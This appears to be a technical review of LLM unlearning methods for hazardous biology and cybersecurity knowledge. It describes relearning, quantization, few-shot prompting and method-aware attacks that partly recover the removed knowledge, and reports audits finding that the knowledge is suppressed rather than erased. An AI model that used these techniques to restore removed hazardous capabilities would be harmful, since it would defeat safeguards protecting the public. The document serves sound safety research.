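The result follows because removing the first $k$ directions from $cG$ leaves only the later singular values, and the constant $c$ cancels. With singular values of 10, 5 and 1 and $k=2$, the share is $1/126$, or less than 1%.

The first assumption is an idealisation, as the paper states, because RepSelect shrinks the top directions instead of removing them. It is inaccurate for $k=512$ because the filtered update is strongest around the 512th direction, so much of it can lie just inside the region that the proposition treats as empty. The assumption is more accurate for a smaller $k$, but $\epsilon_k$ is then larger.

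The assumption about relearning is less realistic because the attacker starts from the unlearned model, whose errors on hazardous text come largely from the edit. A first gradient step on similar text might be roughly proportional to $G$ if it started from the original model.

A linear layer trained with squared error makes the difference clear. Suppose the original weights $W_0$ are optimal and unlearning changes them to $W_0+D$. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $\mathbf{a}\mathbf{a}^\top$ over the attacker's texts. The gradient at the unlearned weights is

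$$D\,\Sigma .$$

If $D$ avoids the top principal directions of those texts, so does $D\Sigma$. Because training corrects whatever unlearning changed, the relearning update then lies entirely in the subspace where, by the proposition, it should have almost no component.

Low-variance edits are still harder to reverse in this model, but here it is because the attacker's training makes slow progress along those directions, even though it reaches them. Each training step shrinks the edit along a direction in proportion to that direction's variance. At layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, a component in the top tier has about 38 times the forget variance of one in the bottom tier. By the time training has reversed 90% of an edit along the top-tier component, it has reversed only about 6% of an equal edit along the bottom-tier one.

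The paper also claims that an attacker who trains a low-rank LoRA adapter would not interfere with RepSelect's edit at all, on the grounds that the adapter aligns with the strongest directions. Its measurements give this little support. On Llama-3.2-3B, 13–16% of an adapter's measured update fell in the top 50 forget PCs, hardly more than if the update had been spread evenly.

### The minor-components study

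Independent work supports the slower-recovery explanation. Xiao and colleagues tracked the MLP activations of Llama-3.1-8B along each principal component of the forget set before unlearning, after unlearning by gradient ascent, and after relearning. Gradient ascent mostly changed the dominant components, those with the highest variance. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along these components, but considerably less along the minor ones.

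They also derive the pattern by treating the network as linear around its current weights and assuming that the attacker's texts share the forget set's dominant directions. The fraction recovered along component $k$ after $T$ relearning steps is then approximately

$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the component's variance and $c$ a constant. Recovery along minor components therefore takes many more steps. They add that gradients along these components tend to cancel out across a batch of texts, so even a very long attack may not rebuild them reliably.

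Xiao and colleagues agree with the CIR and RepSelect papers about where lasting edits should go, but for a slightly different reason. In their analysis, a component's dominance depends only on how much *hazardous* sentences vary along it, so they can explain shallow forgetting without any overlap with benign text. That overlap matters for the damage to benign capabilities. The same directions could therefore cause both shallow forgetting and damage, through separate mechanisms.

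The paper's own change to the loss, which ignores the dominant components, had little effect alone but worked better when combined with CIR's collapse. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions after relearning.

| Loss | With collapse | With collapse and the changed loss |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50.5% | 43.3% |
| MLP-breaking | 37.2% | 31.6% |

Relearning raised the best version's accuracy by only 5.7 points. The biology results show less benefit. For RMU, the collapse lowered accuracy after relearning only from 49.8% to 47.6%, although it cut the rise in WikiText loss from 30% to 1%. As on the cybersecurity questions, the collapse alone reduced RMU's damage to benign capabilities far more than it made the forgotten content harder to recover.

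### Benign text and quantization

In the main RepSelect experiments, the attacker trained on hazardous or abusive text. Sondej and colleagues also tried training Llama on benign text, along with quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer bits without any training. The table gives answer probabilities on the biology questions.

| Test | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
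| Training on other hazardous facts | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| Training on ordinary biology pages | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| Training on WikiText | 16.3% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 16.2% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 14.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |

Training on the biology pages directly tests the prediction about repair, and the result doesn't support it. The training raised the NPO model's score by 0.5 points, but it also raised the original model's by 0.6. The gap between them went from 2.3 points to 2.4, so the training recovered essentially none of the knowledge NPO had removed. Even training on the hazardous facts reduced the gap only to 2.0. NPO does badly here mainly because it removes so little knowledge within the disruption limit, not because the attacker recovers it.

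A gap of 2.3 points also leaves little to repair, so the test can't rule out the mechanism. Sondej and colleagues cite work by Hu and colleagues (2025) in which benign text from the same field did restore unlearned models. A better test would start with a baseline that had forgotten much more, even if that caused more disruption.

Rounding the weights to 4 bits affected NPO more than any of the training did. It lowered the original model's score and slightly raised NPO's, leaving a gap of 0.7 points. A small edit can disappear when the changed weight rounds to the same value as the original. RepSelect remained 12.8 points below the original model under the same rounding.

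### Examples in the prompt

An attacker who cannot change the weights can still put examples in the prompt. Placing five solved biology questions before each test question raised the score of the NPO version of Llama from 13.9% to 51.1%, close to the original model's 51.7%. A prompt can't repair weights, so NPO must have left the knowledge intact and usable. Suppression explains the recovery better here than broken representations do.

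RepSelect's biology score stayed at 0.1% or below, but this is hard to interpret. The paper describes the score as accuracy in one place and as answer probability in another. If it is accuracy on four-choice questions, a model that had only lost the facts would still score about 25% by guessing, so RepSelect may have stopped the model from answering in the expected form.

The results on animal abuse raise a similar doubt about whether RepSelect's robustness to prompting comes with the low disruption reported for the main experiments. With no examples in the prompt, RepSelect scored 0.0% on Llama, compared with 12.8% in the fine-tuning experiments. Sondej and colleagues tuned the two sets of models separately, and such a low score for responses made up mostly of ordinary words suggests that the edit was much stronger in the prompting experiments. RepSelect's lead was also small, with a score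 of 1.3% after five examples compared with 2.0% for GradDiff.

### Attackers who know the method

Sondej and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows how RepSelect works and applies the same kind of filter to the relearning updates. This concentrates relearning in the directions that RepSelect edited. The table gives the highest answer probability during ten passes.

| Model and target | No attack | Ordinary relearning | Adapted relearning |
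|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, biology | 1.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Llama, animal abuse | 12.8% | 17.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen, biology | 2.3% | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| Qwen, animal abuse | 9.0% | 18.3% | 10.2% |

The adapted version recovered less than ordinary relearning in all four cases. A second version, which removed the strongest directions from relearning, reached 2.7% for Llama on biology. Sondej and colleagues conclude that knowing the method gives an attacker no advantage, but two unsuccessful designs can't establish this. Both designs restrict training to the directions in which, according to the linear analysis, training progresses most slowly. The researchers invite others to design more such attacks.

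Ordinary relearning also left both models more likely to produce abusive responses than the original models were before any attack (15.6% for Llama and 12.8% for Qwen). Some of this rise may reflect new learning rather than recovery of the forgotten content.

### Audits of other unlearned models

Evidence from inside other models also points towards suppression. In November 2026, Inc. Russia reported that two Anthropic researchers had examined 23 models made to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge. On standard tests, the knowledge seemed almost gone, but 14 of the models still gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones on most of the questions they could previously answer.

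Some edits prevented the model from forming the right answer, while others suppressed it in the last stages of processing. Changing the activity of a few dozen neurons out of about 460,000 partly restored the knowledge. Such a small change is unlikely to have rebuilt general concepts damaged throughout the network, but because the recovery was only partial, some of the loss may be real.

Their explanation of why full removal is difficult is closer to Sondej and Yang's. A fact is usually spread over many neurons that also process other information, so removing it completely can harm useful abilities. The two accounts are compatible if a method that must protect those abilities suppresses the answer instead of erasing the fact.

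Prompts alone also worked in Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026). The attacks succeeded in 72.8–84.3% of attempts against fine-tuning-based unlearning, compared with 87.5% without unlearning, according to 何 (2026) in *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成*.

### Distillation instead of a deeper edit

If edits to a finished model mostly hide knowledge, a developer could train a new model instead. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues apply ordinary unlearning, then train a freshly initialised network to imitate the unlearned model using only its outputs. Knowledge that remains in the old weights but never affects those outputs can't pass to the new network. On this view, the initial unlearning can be shallow as long as the developer doesn't release the edited weights.

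Sondej and colleagues accept that distillation works, but point out that it takes about as much compute as pretraining, while a RepSelect run takes 5 to 20 minutes. They also reject the broader doubt about editing finished models, arguing that an edit can last if it stays within directions an attacker cannot easily reach.

Sondej and colleagues' results support this reply for hazardous facts under the attacks they tried. On Llama and biology, RepSelect lowered the answer probability by 14 points, and the strongest attack restored less than 2 of them. The reply is much weaker for tendencies, because ordinary relearning raised the animal abuse scores substantially. It also doesn't settle whether the facts are absent from the weights, since the score after an attack could also be low if the facts were hidden separately. They did not test a distilled model, so their experiments don't show how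 much less deeply the less compute-intensive method unlearns.

Distillation has its own weakness, because it can pass on anything the old model's outputs reveal. A network trained to match the full output probabilities of a model like the 14 in the Anthropic audit could also learn to prefer the correct hazardous answers.

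## The trade-off between forgetting and retained performance

RepSelect removed most of the hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B within a tight disruption limit, and most of that forgetting persisted after fine-tuning. A developer would want to know how much more forgetting a looser limit would allow, and whether the limit accounts for the damage users would notice.

### Reading a trade-off curve

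An unlearning run traces a curve on a graph with damage to benign abilities on the horizontal axis and remaining hazardous knowledge on the vertical axis. The curve starts at the top left with the original model and moves down and to the right as the model loses both hazardous knowledge and benign abilities. The ideal result is at the bottom left. One method is clearly better than another if its curve is lower at every level of damage a developer might accept.

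One point from each curve is enough to compare two methods only when one method does better on both axes. When Li and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B, the model scored 31.2% on the hazardous biology questions and 57.1% on MMLU after RMU. It scored 43.8% and 51.2% after SCRUB, an older method that pushes a model away from a frozen copy of itself on forget texts and towards the copy on retain texts. RMU therefore removed more of the hazardous knowledge and also preserved more general performance. If it had removed more but preserved less, the two points wouldn't show which method was better, because a gentler RMU run might have beaten SCRUB on both axes.

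A single pair of scores can also misrepresent the method that produced it. In the first version of the paper, SCRUB scored 45.2% on the hazardous biology questions and 7.09 on MT-Bench, which rates a model's conversation from 1 to 10. In a later version, its hazardous accuracy was almost the same, at 43.8%, but its MT-Bench score was 1.43, and the model could hardly hold a conversation. The two runs presumably used different settings.

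The vertical axis should show the post-attack score, because several baselines looked about as good as RepSelect on animal abuse until the attack.

### RepSelect at looser limits

Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with its baselines on Llama-3.1-8B and the WMDP biology questions, at several limits on WikiText KL divergence from 0.003 to 0.3. They let each method train for up to 100 passes so that all of them reached each limit.

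RepSelect's post-attack score fell from 7.7% at the tightest limit to 3.8% at the standard limit of 0.01 and 0.5% at the loosest. No baseline got below 11%, and the original model scored 16.8%.

RepSelect's returns diminish quickly as the divergence limit rises. The first 0.003 of divergence lowers the probability by 9.1 percentage points, the next 0.007 by 3.9, and the remaining 0.29 by only 3.3. The relative decline is steadier, as each tenfold increase in the limit cuts the probability to about a quarter.

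The original model scored 71.3% on MMLU. RepSelect kept the score between 68.7% and 70.4% with limits up to 0.03, but it fell to 61.4% at a limit of 0.1 and 49.4% at 0.3. At that loosest limit, the model had lost almost half of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing. Selectivity therefore makes the trade-off much less severe but does not remove it, since lowering the answer probability from 3.8% to 0.5% also lowered the MMLU score by about 20 points.

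Even the standard limit may slightly reduce performance. RepSelect lost between 0.9 and 2.6 points at that limit, compared with 0.2 points in the group's separate MMLU test. Some of this loss is probably noise, since the baselines scored between 68% and 72%, with some scoring higher than the original model.

The baselines stayed in that range even at the loosest limit, so RepSelect lowered the MMLU score far more than they did at the same WikiText divergence of 0.3. Lost biology knowledge can't explain all of RepSelect's 22-point drop, because the average would fall by only about 10 points if a dozen of MMLU's 57 subjects fell to the level of guessing.

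One likely reason is that WikiText divergence mostly reflects common features of prose, so the baselines reach the divergence limit by editing those features and changing ordinary wording. Because RepSelect leaves them largely unchanged, it can alter a good deal of rarer knowledge before reaching the limit. This larger edit may also have damaged the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

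WikiText divergence may therefore understate the damage that selective methods do. Within the range tested, RepSelect's lead doesn't depend on this metric, because RepSelect also forgets much more than the baselines at similar MMLU scores of around 70%. How the methods compare at 50% or 60% is unknown, since no baseline's score fell that far.

The sweep covers one model and one forget set. It also reused the settings that had worked best at a limit of 0.01, so retuning might help the baselines at looser limits. RepSelect's advantage also varies with the limit. At the standard limit, its drop in answer probability was 6.5 times NPO's, but if the best baseline came close to 11% at the loosest limit, the ratio was only about 3.

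### Damage that the averages hide

When Li and colleagues used the final version of RMU to unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity, average MMLU accuracy held up, but accuracy in some subjects fell. On their project's web page, they had described an early version as leaving MMLU accuracy "nearly untouched". The table gives accuracy before and after unlearning with the final version.

| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
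|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4% → 25.9% | 57.2% → 22.3% | 50.0% → 34.3% |
| College biology | 68.1% → 63.2% | 88.9% → 84.0% | 82.6% → 81.3% |
| Computer security | 65.0% → 45.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% | 80.0% → 58.0% |
| College computer science | 50.0% → 49.0% | 63.0% → 57.0% | 64.0% → 67.0% |
| All subjects | 58.1% → 57.1% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Virology scores fell to about the level of guessing on two of the three models. A drop of 26.5 points in one subject lowers an equally weighted average of 57 subjects by less than half a point. Such an average would also hide most of the damage to medicine and chemistry in the suite of models with graded separation.

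After unlearning, Zephyr-7B lost more of its above-chance score on MMLU virology, a benign subject, than on the targeted hazardous biology questions (97% versus 84%). Mixtral lost 63% on virology and 82% on the hazardous biology questions. Losses on computer security were 40–64%, compared with 79–84% on the hazardous cybersecurity questions.

MMLU virology is a crude test, though. GPT-4 scored 58.2% on it and 93.9% on college biology, which suggests that many of the virology questions are faulty or unusually obscure. Some may also test facts that WMDP treats as hazardous, since 228 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions fall under "dual-use virology".

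MMLU can also miss damage to a model's conversational ability. LLMU, another baseline in the same tests, left Zephyr-7B with 44.7% on MMLU but an MT-Bench score of 1.00, the lowest possible. In its WMDP experiments, the newer paper *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* still reports one average MMLU score per model, and it uses WikiText as the retain set.

The most direct evidence of RepSelect's effect on benign biology comes from a test on 57 web passages. Sondej and colleagues gave the unlearned Llama model the first 64 tokens of each passage and measured the word overlap between its continuation and the next 32 tokens. Overlap fell from 31.3% to 30.8% after unlearning, a difference of fewer than ten words across all 57 passages. The baselines scored 30.7–31.3%.

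This result makes severe damage to the model's biological prose unlikely. But a fluent continuation with the wrong gene name would score almost as well as a correct one, and ordinary biology pages may rarely mention virology. A stronger test would use questions about benign virology as close as possible to the hazardous facts. The researchers did something similar in their RWKU experiments on famous people, where they recorded answers to 275 questions about the ten people whose facts the model should keep.

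### The forget texts

The same algorithm can do more or less damage depending on the texts the developer gives it. For each WMDP question, Sondej and Yang had GPT-4.1 write short sentences that state the hazardous fact and little else. For a question about the risk of producing viruses from sequence data alone, these sentences state only the risk, while Deeb and Roger's earlier versions each add a second sentence about the need for careful oversight.

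With the added sentence, a cross-entropy loss also trains the model against ordinary phrases about care and oversight, which appear in benign text too.

Repeating the same padding across texts makes this worse. Suppose each of 100 texts contributes one gradient of length 1 from its fact and another from its padding. The facts differ, so their gradients point in roughly independent directions and add up to a vector of length about 10. If the padding is always the same, its gradients add up to length 100 and account for 99% of the update's squared length. A filter that removes common directions should remove much of the padding's gradient, so padding probably harms plain GradDiff more than it harms CIR or RepSelect.

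Sondej and Yang report that leaving out unnecessary text greatly reduced disruption, but give no figures. They also note that for most questions their sentences differed less from the earlier ones than in this example.

GPT-4.1 wrote 20 sentences per question, but unlearning worked better with only the first three, probably because the earliest sentences were better. This seems to conflict with Yoon and colleagues' finding that paraphrasing the forget set into varied forms helps. Both can be true if variety helps only while the sentences stay accurate and concise. Comparing the first three sentences with three random ones from the same 20 would test whether quality is the reason.

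Published corpora are much less concentrated. Sondej and Yang describe those for biology and cybersecurity as mostly benign. Li and colleagues developed RMU using a biology corpus of the research papers behind the WMDP questions, and a paper with one hazardous method also contains background, statistics and ordinary virology. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub for passages using terms such as "network sniffing" and "dynamic analysis", had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive content, and kept those rated 9 or higher, though defenders use many of the same techniques.

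RMU's losses in virology and computer security may therefore come partly from the texts. Li and colleagues recommend their subject-specific retain sets to improve precision, but these sets leave out much of what needs protection. The biology set excludes papers that match keywords from the hazardous topics, which probably removes a good deal of benign virology. The search terms for the computing set cover databases, operating systems and web development, but not defensive security.

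The choice of retain texts mattered less in one experiment on tendencies, which targeted animal abuse. Sondej and colleagues found that the ordinary safe examples already in the dataset worked about as well as the closely matched rewritten ones.

### How closeness to the target affects the cost

If shared structure causes the damage, performance should fall most on subjects close to the target. The RMU results fit this prediction, as do those of *PreUnlearn*. With RMU, performance fell far more on virology and computer security than on college biology and college computer science.

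Li and colleagues also tried targets that are more separate from the rest of MMLU. They used RMU to unlearn physics, law or economics and tested a neighbouring subject each time, which was mathematics for physics, jurisprudence for law and econometrics for economics. Unlearning physics greatly lowered physics scores but hardly changed mathematics scores.

The contrast with virology is only suggestive, because the two experiments differ in more than the overlap between their forget and retain sets. The physics forget set came from textbooks instead of research papers, and the researchers had removed most equations and exercises from it. RMU therefore trained on little mathematical text, which may have preserved the model's mathematical ability even if the model uses the same features for physics and mathematics. A cleaner experiment would vary only the overlap, keeping the subject and style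 of text fixed. The graded suite comes closer to this by keeping the texts fixed and changing the model.

### From hundreds of facts to a whole field

The tests of CIR and RepSelect cover a small and unusually clear-cut part of each field. Sondej and Yang started from a version of WMDP that excludes duplicates and questions that test skills. They then kept only questions with answers shorter than 60 characters, because long answers consist mostly of harmless words. This left 189 of the original 1,273 biology questions and 298 of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions, about 15% of each. Real hazards also include long laboratory procedures and troubleshooting, where the harmful part is harder to separate from the rest.

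The KL divergence from removing more facts depends on how the edits combine. Suppose unlearning the 189 biology questions uses up the standard KL limit of 0.01. For small edits, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the edit's length, so if the edits for different facts are independent, their divergences add up. Removing ten times as many facts equally well would then require a limit of 0.1, and removing thirty times as many, about 5,700, would require 0.3. At those limits in the budget sweep, Llama's MMLU score fell to 61.4% and 49.4%, respectively.

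If the edits all push along the same benign direction, the damage grows with the square of the number of facts, and ten times as many facts would bring it to 1.0. But one edit may remove several related facts at once, and spreading the change over thousands of facts may reduce MMLU performance less than unlearning 189 questions more aggressively. Sondej and colleagues leave larger knowledge sets to future work, and a good result on a few hundred facts doesn't show what the trade-off would be for all of hazardous virology.

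### Knowledge with both harmful and benign uses

A larger forget set would also contain more knowledge with legitimate uses. Barez and colleagues argue that this limits unlearning as a safety measure, however good the algorithm is. Some information is both useful and dangerous, and a model may combine harmless pieces of knowledge into something harmful. They consider privacy the most workable use of unlearning, since the developer has to remove specific, identifiable data rather than control a broad capability.

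Their argument concerns a different problem from the one Sondej and Yang set out to solve. A fact about turning anthrax into a weapon is distinct from a fact about diagnosing it, even though the model may use the same representation of anthrax for both. A selective method can in principle remove the first and keep the second by editing only what distinguishes them. How well this works depends on the model, the data and the filter.

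When the same fact has both harmful and benign uses, unlearning can't remove one use and keep the other. WMDP includes questions on engineering viral vectors, modified viruses that carry genes into cells. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this research has significant benefits for treatments such as gene therapy, but judge that wide public access to it has little value and could be harmful. That is a judgement about who should have the knowledge, but if an attacker and a gene therapist ask the model the same question, the activations are identical and the output gradients differ only in sign. Any edit that makes the answer unavailable to one therefore makes it unavailable to the other. If the developer puts the fact in the retain set, a method that protects that set perfectly can't remove the fact.

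A perfectly selective edit is still useful because it limits the loss to the fact itself. RMU damaged virology performance well beyond the hazardous questions, and at least part of that damage was avoidable. The developer must still decide whether removing the fact is worth the remaining loss.

Harmful knowledge need not be stored as a fact, because a model may be able to reconstruct it. Barez and colleagues suggest that after a developer removes a particular chemical synthesis, a model might work it out again from the chemistry it still knows, or find another route to a harmful substance. Selective unlearning doesn't prevent this and could even make it easier, because it leaves intact the underlying chemistry that a blunter method would partly damage.

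The risk that a model will deduce removed knowledge from the general principles it retains depends on the knowledge and the model. No model can deduce an arbitrary detail, such as the name of a software setting, from general principles, but a capable one might deduce a reaction step. The experiments on CIR and RepSelect can't measure this risk because their question sets leave out skill-based questions and test mainly recall.

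Unlearning everything that might contribute to a dangerous answer would probably remove far too much. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) gives the example of high school chemistry. Li and colleagues wrote 408 chemistry questions to measure hazardous knowledge but, for a similar reason, did not try to unlearn it. They were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general capabilities.

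For knowledge that some people legitimately need, Li and colleagues propose controlling access instead of looking for a better edit to the model. A company would offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. The company would have to verify its users' identities and keep the original weights private. This doesn't work for open-weight models, because publishing the original for virologists would also give it to everyone else.
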